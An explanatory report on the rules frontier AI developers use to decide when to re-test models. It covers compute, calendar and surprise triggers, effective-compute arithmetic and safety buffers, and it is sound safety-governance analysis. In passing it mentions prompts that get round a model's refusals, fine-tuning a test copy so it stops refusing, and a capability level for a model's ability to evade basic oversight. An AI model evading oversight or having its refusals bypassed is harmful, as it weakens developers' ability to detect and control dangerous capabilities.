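# General-capability and surprise-based triggers for re-examining frontier AI models

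## Why safety policies need a rule for when to test a model again

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can do. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for a short list of dangers, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Most of these companies have also published rules for when to test a model again, and some of those rules mention no particular danger. A developer may have to repeat its tests because it has used a certain amount of additional computing power in training, six months have passed, a new version clearly outperforms the last one tested, or something happened that nobody had predicted.

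Safety policies need a rule for when to test a model again because a model keeps changing after its developer has tested it, and thorough testing takes too long to repeat after every change.

### How a model changes, and why a test result goes stale

A developer begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns from a very large collection of text and other data. During training, the developer saves copies of the network, called checkpoints. Next comes post-training, which can add new skills. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training in which the system receives a reward for good results). The developer then connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, releases it, and continues to update it.

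Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same initial training run. This simplifies bookkeeping, but it also lets a developer truthfully describe a model as tested when the version now in use differs a good deal from the one that was tested. To address this, the framework provides for additional testing of new versions.

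A test can also come too early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may reveal little about an early checkpoint before fine-tuning. A low score at that point may reflect the model's unfinished state more than the limits of what it will be able to do.

Test results can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, explains in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that better prompts and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) can substantially improve performance. A model that refuses harmful requests may also still have the harmful ability, and someone may later find a prompt that gets round the refusal. Testers therefore try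 to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may fine-tune a copy so that it no longer refuses, or give it the best available tools. Even so, in the version of its Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, so this wording may change.

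OpenAI's model Astra is a recent example. The company first judged that Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra did meet that level, citing further evidence and additional evaluations. This further examination made the earlier finding out of date, whether or not the model had changed.

Although results age this quickly, developers can't test all the time, because the more thorough tests take too much time and too many resources. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks within days. Checking whether a model can remove a specific obstacle to an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes between a few days and a couple of weeks for a model near a level of concern, and longer if testers find something.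 Simulations of a whole attack, in which some participants work with the model and others without it, use so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model. A developer that regularly produces new checkpoints therefore has to choose which ones to put through the more thorough tests.

Developers can test models at fixed stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed requiring companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Stage reviews determine when a model is first tested, but they give less guidance on when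 to test it again after public release, because it has no stages left and continues to change. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of possible practices for developers, included new risk assessments after fine-tuning, after a model gains access to tools, and after unexpected developments that might have changed an earlier result.

### Safety frameworks and what they list

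The rules for repeat testing are usually part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protective measures each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which covered when or how often to test. GovAI adds that the frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

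A listed hazard is a danger that a framework names in advance. The most common ones are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. For each, most frameworks define one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new kinds of weapon.

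Developers have good reasons to work from a list of named dangers. The UK government advised them to tie their thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Nobody can write such a test for an unnamed danger. Safeguards also take time to prepare, and their designers need to know which dangers to guard against.

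### The foresight problem

A list of dangers covers only those its writers thought of. Google DeepMind's staff set thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. A path that nobody foresaw has no threshold or test, so a model could acquire the ability to follow it and still pass every test in the company's framework.

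Comparing companies' lists of risks gives some idea of how much a list can leave out. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation, while Meta listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Some of this variation is deliberate, because companies disagree about which harms a framework should cover. But the lists also change. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's first four domains, which were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and expected to add others. The company added harmful manipulation in September 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The April 2026 version has a further level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to work out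 the details of its own setting. These additions suggest that the company later judged its original list incomplete, but they do not show that any model had acquired an unlisted ability before the company added it.

Developers can therefore correct a list, and Google DeepMind continues to look for further risk domains. It reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. But new capabilities may appear between reviews. The Frontier Model Forum warns that large and rapid improvements may bring entirely new capabilities or risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend). Neither source measures how often such changes happen.

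Tests can miss risks that developers have already identified. The UK government warned in 2023 that no set of predefined observations was likely to detect all identified risks reliably enough, and suggested that developers also draw on expert forecasts and unexpected findings from exploratory work. The foresight problem is different because developers have no test to improve when they haven't identified the hazard.

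### When to look, what to look for and what to do

Discussions of safety frameworks often fail to distinguish between triggers, assessments and responses. A trigger is a rule for when a developer must examine a model. The assessment is the examination itself, and it determines what the testers look for. The response is what the developer does about the findings.

Under its current procedure, Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment, a thorough round of dangerous-capability testing, before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions it starts with screening, a first check that takes less work, usually after a post-training run. Staff look at factors such as the model's size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks. A full assessment follows if the new version is materially more capable and the company believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons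 for accepting the risk. Everything before the full assessment is part of the trigger, although the condition about risk requires the company to form an opinion on a question that the full assessment is supposed to settle.

The full assessment then measures how close the model is to the thresholds for the listed hazards. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its most serious capability levels. The gap is a safety buffer meant to keep a model from passing the serious level between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response, which may include tighter security or restrictions on the model's use. If the risk still looks acceptable and the model is far from the serious level, the response may simply be to set a new alert threshold.

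Triggers and capability thresholds should be kept apart because mistakes in each have different consequences. A trigger that fires without good cause takes up some days or weeks of testing, whereas a developer that wrongly concludes a model has crossed a capability threshold may hold back a product or build safeguards the product did not need. A developer can therefore make a trigger much more sensitive than a threshold for safeguards. The two are easy to confuse in a written policy. Anthropic's current policy, for instance, treats a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress as one way of crossing the capability threshold for automated research. Such a doubling therefore calls for safeguards, even though the clause reads like a trigger.

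### The four parts of a trigger

Any trigger has four parts. The signal is the quantity or event that the developer watches. The baseline is the earlier model, trend or forecast that the developer compares it with. The firing rule sets how far the signal must depart from the baseline to set off an examination. The fourth part is the examination itself.

A hypothetical developer has one model on the market. The signal is the model's average score on a fixed set of programming, science and planning tasks, and the baseline is the score of the last version that was fully assessed. The firing rule is a gain of ten points or more over the baseline, and the examination is two weeks of testing by a specialist team. The scores over a year are as follows.

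| Version | Score | Gain over last fully assessed version | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (fully assessed) | 52 | – | – |
| April (more post-training) | 57 | 5 | 5 |
| July (more post-training) | 61 | 9 | 4 |
| September (web browser added) | 66 | 14 | 5 |

The trigger fires in September. If the developer had used the previous version as its baseline, the trigger would never have fired, because no single step was larger than five points. The model would have gained fourteen points without a new examination. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing new versions with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment.

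The other parts can fail as well. If the staff run the September test without the browser, the signal may fail to elicit the model's full ability, so the score stays at 61 and the trigger does not fire. A model that already scores 93 out of 100 cannot gain ten points however much it improves, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks on which models can still improve. The firing rule also has to allow for noise. If repeated runs of the same model differ by three points, a two-point rule will constantly call in the specialist team even when the model has not changed. And if the team tests only for help with weapons and cyberattacks, it may miss a model that has become very good at persuading people to hand over their savings, even though the trigger fired at the right time.

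Triggers that name no hazard fall into seven families, which differ mainly in their signal and baseline:

- A compute trigger fires after a set increase in the computing power behind a model, usually with an adjustment for better algorithms; an earlier Anthropic policy used a factor of four.
- A time trigger fires after a set number of months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change.
- A comparison trigger fires when a model is clearly more capable than the last one tested.
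- A forecast trigger fires when a result falls outside a prediction that the developer wrote down in advance.
- A trend trigger fires when progress across a series of models departs from its earlier rate.
- An open-ended search has testers explore a model without a fixed list, and an unexpected finding starts a closer examination.
- An event trigger fires after release, when an incident, a report of misuse or an outsider's discovery casts doubt on the earlier result.

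These rules name no specific hazard. They could help find an unlisted one only if the signal changed when the unlisted ability appeared, and if the people who then examined the model could recognise something they had not set out to find.

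## Testing again after a fixed increase in effective compute

The first safety frameworks tied repeat testing to the amount of computation used in training. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so a developer can treat a fixed increase in computation as a warning that its last test results may no longer hold. Three leading developers wrote such rules between September 2023 and May 2024. Each chose a different size of increase, and all three later moved to other rules.

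### The first three intervals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, set the shortest interval. OpenAI planned to test its models before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so in principle a breakthrough already raises it. Listing breakthroughs separately also covered any that OpenAI's measure of effective compute failed to reflect.

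Three months earlier, Anthropic (2023) had committed to testing for early signs of danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Its policy still included the factor of four in March 2025, as one way of deciding that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a full assessment.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a separate clause for fine-tuning. It estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure matches a common rule of thumb that developers should increase a model's size and training data in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

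These intervals could require tests in the middle of a training run. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes a summary in which OpenAI's tests come at every doubling "during training runs". Suppose a 100-day run adds effective compute at a steady rate and ends with ten times as much as the last tested model had. It matches the old model's effective compute on day 10. A 2x rule then requires tests on days 20, 40 and 80, a 4x rule on day 40, and a 6x rule on day 60.

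### What effective compute measures

Anthropic defines effective compute in a footnote. An increase by a factor of K means that the model's performance on the relevant tasks has improved by an amount "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". For example, if a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a better training method, and the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the compute, then K is 4.

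Google DeepMind used "effective compute" for a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute using scaling laws. These are formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it. OpenAI set its 2x rule without defining the term. The three companies' numbers may therefore not be on the same scale.

The calculation usually starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as training compute rises. In its simplest form the relationship is

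L = A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from earlier models. If the baseline model used compute C₀ and had loss L₀, multiplying its compute by K would give a new loss of

L₁ = A × (K × C₀)^(−a) = L₀ × K^(−a)

and rearranging gives

K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/a)

The developer measures the loss of both models on the same text and works out K, whatever the new model cost to train.

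The constant a is small, so large increases in compute produce small changes in loss. With a = 0.05, a twofold increase lowers loss by about 3%, a fourfold increase by about 7% and a sixfold increase by about 9%. A baseline loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.93, 1.87 and 1.83 respectively.

K is very sensitive to error because, with a = 0.05, the formula raises the ratio of the losses to the power of 20. If the developer's measurement of the new loss is 1% too low, a true fourfold increase looks like 4.9x. If it is 1% too high, the same increase looks like 3.3x, and a 4x trigger does not fire. An error in a has a similar effect. A fall in loss that implies a 4x increase when a is 0.05 implies 5.7x when a is 0.04 and 3.2x when a is 0.06. Some of the loss also comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. More careful versions of the formula subtract an estimate of this amount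 from both losses, but that estimate may also be wrong.

Even an accurate K is a weak guide to a model's new abilities. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the whole attempt, a model that improves from 80% to 90% accuracy on each step raises its success rate on the task from 11% to 35%, and at 95% per step it reaches 60%. Smooth improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to finish the task. A fixed interval limits how far loss can fall between tests, but it doesn't firmly limit how much a dangerous ability can improve. Thezvi raised a broader version of this worry about OpenAI's plan to learn from one release to the next, warning that the company might fail to anticipate progress in exactly the most dangerous cases, when it is discontinuous.

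### How many months an interval lasts

To convert an interval into months, a developer needs to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of G each year, a K-fold increase takes 12 × ln K / ln G months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and increases of 2x, 4x and 6x take about three, six and eight months.

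Anthropic worked from similar figures in early 2025. Using research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, it estimated that compute had grown 4.2x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8x a year. Including an informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training brought the total to 35x a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated much faster growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 6x a year, though with very wide uncertainty. The table shows the length of each interval, in months, under these assumptions.

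| Assumed growth per year | 2x | 4x | 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (compute alone) | 5.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 15x (compute 5x, efficiency 3x) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 30x (compute 5x, efficiency 6x) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 35x (compute 4.2x, efficiency 2.8x, post-training 3x) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

Doubling the estimate for algorithmic efficiency shortens each interval by only about a fifth, so the uncertainty in Epoch AI's later figure matters less than whether a developer counts algorithmic gains at all. A developer that counted only raw compute would wait ten months before a 4x trigger applied, instead of five or six.

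The figures in months are averages, but effective compute increases in jumps as new models arrive. If a company trains one large model a year and each has 15 times the effective compute of the last, all three rules require a new test of the finished model. The choice of interval then affects only how often the company tests during the training run. The choice matters more for a company that releases small improvements every few weeks, because it may release several before their combined effect is large enough to require a test.

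A short interval also means spending more of the year on assessments. Anthropic wanted to finish a full assessment, including the decision that followed it, within about a month of the trigger being met. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, a company that took a month for each assessment would spend about a third of the year on them under a 2x rule, and about a sixth under a 4x rule.

### The safety buffer

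A safety buffer, the gap between a warning level and a capability threshold, has to cover whatever progress a model makes between tests. Google DeepMind tied the size of its first buffer directly to its interval. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that it was confident a model would pass while still at least six times in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the threshold. (Passing one of these tests is bad news, since it means that the model can do something that brings it closer to being dangerous.)

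Anthropic's first policy also used a 6x buffer, according to the list of changes in a later version, but combined it with tests at every 4x increase in effective compute. Suppose, as a worst case, that a dangerous ability appears at 60 units of effective compute, so a 6x buffer puts the warning level at 10 units, and a developer tests a model at 9.9 units and finds no warning sign. Under a 4x rule, the next test comes at 39.6 units, and the developer gets its warning when effective compute is about 1.5x short of the dangerous level. At 15-fold annual growth, that leaves a little under two months. If the assessment takes a month, the developer has less than four weeks to put safeguards in place. Under a 6x rule, the next test comes at 59.4 units, about a day before the ability appears.

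The buffer must therefore be at least as large as the interval to catch the model in time, and larger if the developer needs time to respond. Google DeepMind's wording allowed a buffer larger than 6x, because its tests could provide an earlier warning. With a buffer of only 6x, however, the company would have had almost no time to prepare in the worst case and would have had to rely on its commitment to pause deployment or further development.

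This arithmetic also assumes that the developer knows where the threshold is. Nobody has yet built a model that crosses it, so the developer has to guess how much easier a task must be for a model with a sixth of the effective compute to do it. If the guess is wrong, the warning tests might become passable only at 20 units, a third of the threshold of 60. Under the 4x rule, a model that showed no warning sign at 19.9 units would next be tested at 79.6, well past the threshold. Under a 2x rule, the next test would come at 39.8, early enough to detect the warning sign before the threshold, so shorter intervals offer some protection against a badly placed warning level.

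Anthropic removed the 6x figure in October 2024 for roughly this reason. It still hoped to set a precise buffer, but judged that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to support one. Instead, it asked its staff to estimate informally how much further training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests. If the tests placed a model just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. Shortening the interval only for models already close to a threshold saved effort, but it depended on the tests being accurate.

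OpenAI relied on forecasts rather than a numerical buffer. Its restrictions applied if a model reached a dangerous level or was "forecasted to reach" one. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the top level of cybersecurity risk within six months. At 15-fold annual growth, six months' notice is equivalent to a buffer of about 3.9x. A forecast can account for a new technique more easily than a fixed factor can, but it offers no protection against changes the forecasters fail to predict.

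### How a developer measures the increase, and where the measure fails

To apply an effective-compute rule, a developer first chooses the text or tasks for measuring performance. It then fits a curve to the scores of models it trained with different amounts of compute and finds the amount at which the curve matches the new model's score. Dividing that amount by the baseline's compute gives K. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and expected it might later replace the measure.

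The weights can decide whether the trigger fires. Suppose a new model's improvement is equivalent to training the old model with 8x the compute in coding and 2x in science, and the developer averages the proportional falls in loss, assuming the same a for both subjects. If the developer weights the subjects equally, K is exactly 4. If coding counts for three-quarters, K is 5.7 and the trigger fires. If science counts for three-quarters, K is 2.8 and the model gets no full assessment, even though its coding improvement is equivalent to 8x the compute.

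The choice of data also affects how general the trigger is. Anthropic's rule named no hazard, but the company meant to choose the data with its listed hazards in mind. A large gain in coding might trigger new tests, and testers might then notice that some other ability had also improved. But a large gain in an ability the data didn't cover, such as winning a stranger's trust, might not trigger them. Broader data would reduce this problem, but it would also dilute a large gain in one area with small changes in many others.

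Post-training is a more serious issue because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that measures loss at the end of pre-training will miss this improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for such gains and handled them with a separate clause based on calendar time.

Test-time computation, which a model uses while working on an answer, raises the same difficulty. If a developer lets an existing model reason for an hour rather than a minute, the model may solve problems it previously could not. Its training compute and loss stay the same, so K is still 1. The developer could instead compare finished models on difficult problems and estimate how much more pre-training the old model would have needed to match the new one's score. This measure would include the effects of reinforcement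 learning and longer reasoning. But the estimate may lie far beyond any model on the fitted curve, and for some problems no realistic amount of additional pre-training may be enough.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The smaller model can be very capable for its training compute because it benefits from the developer's work on the larger model. A rule that counts only the smaller model's own training compute will therefore underestimate it. Effective compute should do better because it starts from performance, provided that the developer measures the distilled model and does not assume it is weaker than the larger one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included distilled models among those that need testing if their capabilities increase unexpectedly.

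GPT-5 is the clearest case in which raw compute was a misleading guide to capability. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and attributed this to a shift of effort towards post-training. With GPT-4.5 as the baseline, a rule based on raw training compute would not have triggered new testing, whatever factor OpenAI had chosen. An ideal measure of effective compute would have registered GPT-5's improvement, but one based only on pre-training loss could easily have missed it. This caused no gap in testing, because OpenAI had already dropped its 2x rule and GPT-5 needed testing anyway as a new frontier model. But the example undermines the assumption behind all the early rules that a company's next major model would normally come from a larger training run.

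### Whether compute is a good first filter

Lawmakers also use compute, usually as a fixed threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under this law, depends on legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not. Most published arguments about compute concern laws of this kind, but many also apply to developers' own triggers.

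In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They argued that it correlates with capability and risk, that a developer can measure it before a model exists, and that outsiders can verify it. But they considered it an imperfect proxy, and wanted regulators to use evaluations and risk assessments to decide which safeguards were appropriate, rather than relying on compute alone.

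The computer scientist Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can greatly improve a model after training. Scaling laws predict loss better than they predict particular abilities, so a regulator who picks a threshold is claiming to know more than anyone does about which abilities appear at a given scale. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, would probably fail to reduce risk.

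Defenders of compute as a first filter can reply that a false alarm leads only to some weeks of unnecessary testing. This answers the complaint that many large models are harmless, but not the complaint about small or heavily post-trained models, because if the filter misses them, they never get the closer testing that would reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler accepted that regulators should combine compute with other measures. Anthropic's policy in 2025 similarly required a full assessment if either the 4x condition or the time condition was met, and allowed the responsible officer to order one when neither was.

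A developer's interval avoids Hooker's objection that a fixed legal threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, because a rule such as "four times the last model tested" moves with the company's own models. The developer only has to judge how much change makes an old result unreliable, not identify the exact scale at which danger begins. It still has to estimate that scale if it wants to set a safety buffer.

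Effective compute answers another objection because it counts better algorithms, but it loses much of what made raw compute attractive. Outsiders can estimate raw compute from the number of chips and the length of a run, and a developer can plan it before training starts. Effective compute depends on the results of a model the developer has at least partly trained, on a curve fitted to private data, and on weights the developer chose. A regulator could check the calculation only with the developer's help. A company under pressure to release could also make defensible choices that keep K at 3.8.

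Developments since 2024 support Hooker's view that compute triggers miss some models. Reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use, neither of which a pre-training measure captures. A compute trigger is still useful when a company carries out a much larger training run, because the company knows the planned size months in advance and can book testers and prepare safeguards before it has a model to test. But if compute were the only general trigger, too many improvements would go unexamined.

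### How the numbers disappeared

Google DeepMind (2025) was the first of the three to drop its interval. In version 2.0 of its framework, from 4 February 2025, it removed the factor of six and said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It kept a safety buffer but no longer gave its size, and said it might test more often or adjust its warning levels if progress became too fast for the buffer. The main text gives no reason for the change. In version 1.0, the company had aimed to put the framework into effect by early 2025, so the 6x rule may have been fully in effect only briefly, or not at all.

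OpenAI dropped the 2x rule in April 2025. It did not include the removal among the twelve key changes it listed to its framework, but its general explanation for the revision suggests a reason. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", which allowed it to release better models more often. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that these improvements sometimes came without major new training runs. Testing again each time effective compute doubles makes little sense if OpenAI expects to miss many improvements that way.

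In its place, OpenAI planned to run automated tests on every model covered by the framework before deployment, with more thorough investigations where needed. This is stricter before external release, because a new frontier model needs testing even if its effective compute has risen by only 10%. It is looser during training, when OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts and analysis of possible threats suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Under the old rule, a doubling of effective compute was enough to require a test partway through a run.

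Removing the numerical threshold makes the rules harder for outsiders to enforce. If a company promises to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, an auditor with access to its measurements can tell whether a test is overdue. A promise to test "regularly" is much harder to check. Each company controlled the measurement under the old thresholds, which was a weakness, but the thresholds did commit it to when it would test before it knew what its next model would look like.

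Anthropic kept its interval longest. It explained the removal of the 6x buffer in 2024, but kept the factor of four in its policy through the March 2025 version. Version 3.0, from February 2026, reorganised the policy around Risk Reports, which Anthropic committed to publishing every three to six months. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic explained that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and that it wanted to leave developers flexibility in how they assess risk. This is a reason to avoid fixed tests, but only an indirect reason to drop the fixed interval between them.

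The same revision changed the threshold for automated AI research. In 2025, Anthropic had expressed this threshold as an increase in effective compute. If growth of 35x a year was normal, two years' progress in one year meant an increase of 35 squared, which the company rounded to about 1,000x. In 2026, Anthropic still tested for a doubled rate of progress but did not convert it into a multiple of compute.

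## Testing again after a fixed time to catch fine-tuning gains

A compute rule can miss improvements from fine-tuning, new tools and better prompts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's early policies therefore also called for testing again after a fixed number of months, even if effective compute had barely changed.

### Why the early policies used a calendar

Anthropic's March 2025 policy required a full assessment once six months of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated, including better prompts and agent scaffolding. The company had no metric for the gains from these methods, so it counted calendar time, assuming that six months of ordinary work on a model would add up to a change worth checking.

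Testing at fixed intervals can also catch progress made without the developer. Anthropic wanted its assessments to show that a model was unlikely to become dangerous without "surprising advances" in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. It left some headroom in case a customer modified the model through its fine-tuning service, or a thief improved a stolen copy, in the months after testing. But it admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. If outsiders invent better scaffolding for a model that its developer hasn't changed for six months, the time limit requires a new test even though the 4x compute rule doesn't.

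### From three months to six

In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of "fine-tuning progress". This wording leaves some doubt about whether pauses in the work count towards the three months. A team that fine-tunes a model for one month and then leaves it alone for two has arguably made only one month of progress. Anthropic's rule avoided this ambiguity by referring to calendar time.

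Anthropic also started with a three-month interval, according to the changelog in a later version of its policy. It moved to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. If each assessment takes about a month, testing every three months could take up a third of the year, and testing every six months a sixth. Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable, since frequent tests offer little protection if they are too shallow to find a dangerous ability.

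Lengthening the interval from three months to six allowed more progress between tests, partly because the compute and time conditions worked separately, so a new model could fall just short of both. Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year for post-training gains is about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. If these gains multiply with those from pre-training, a model just under the 4x compute limit could be up to 5.3x ahead of the last tested model after three months and up to 6.9x ahead after six. The first figure is within the 6x safety buffer in Anthropic's original policy, but the second is not. Anthropic removed the numerical buffer in the same revision, so the longer interval did not break a stated margin.

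Google DeepMind dropped its clock together with its compute interval in February 2025.

### Converting a post-training gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the kind of improvement that the clocks were meant to catch. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same result without the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

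1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Add the improvement and measure performance again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that would produce the higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they relied on often gave only a minimum for the gain. In one case, researchers trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose the best of 100 candidate answers to a maths problem. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. The table shows this and four other results from their survey.

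| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | more than 20x on facts, maths and questions about dates | about 0.1% | 1x |
| Prompting to reason step by step | more than 9x on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| An agent that tries and revises solutions | more than 10x on a programming benchmark | none | about 80x |
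| A verifier that picks from 100 answers | more than 26x on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |
| Training to follow instructions | more than 3,900x on following instructions, nothing on many language benchmarks | about 0.31% | 1x |

Where the published results included models of different sizes, Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain more exactly. In another maths test, about 200 times more training compute raised scores by 20 percentage points. A better way of training the verifier, which rewarded it for judging each step of a solution correctly, raised them by 8 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better method is worth

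200^(8/20) ≈ 8

or about an eightfold increase in training compute.

This method can fail when the improvement is large. For a model fine-tuned on mathematical and scientific papers, the same kind of calculation gave a gain of 1,700x on a difficult maths benchmark, and 1,200,000x when the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the assumed relationship between scores and compute was wrong. They had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical benefit.

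Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than 5x as much training compute on the benchmarks they helped with. Any one of these would therefore have exceeded a 2x or 4x limit if the developer had measured effective compute on that benchmark. But post-training gains are often narrow, while more training compute tends to help across many tasks. Instruction training was equivalent to thousands of times more compute on one kind of task but gave no gain on many others, so the choice of test matters a lot.

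The fine-tuning behind these improvements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, these shares come to $500,000 and $5,000, not counting staff time. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people could improve a frontier model than could afford to train one. They suggested a safety buffer to allow for later improvements.

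To choose the interval between tests, a developer would need to know how fast these gains accumulate. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They produced only very rough figures and judged the existing data insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different improvements combine, and for tests that measure performance on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities instead of average benchmark performance.

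Such experiments are easier for improvements to the training process. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a scaled-down GPT-2 with several better algorithms and measured how much compute each saved in reaching the same loss. Loss doesn't reflect the value of a web browser or a better prompt, so this approach can't fill the gap in Anthropic's rule. A gain measured on a small model also may not carry over to a large one. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more.

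### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These estimates were made before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and later evidence is less direct. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 suggests that post-training can substitute for a larger training run, but it does not quantify the gain. Anthropic's figure of 3x a year is informal and combines many techniques. Neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning or of longer reasoning.

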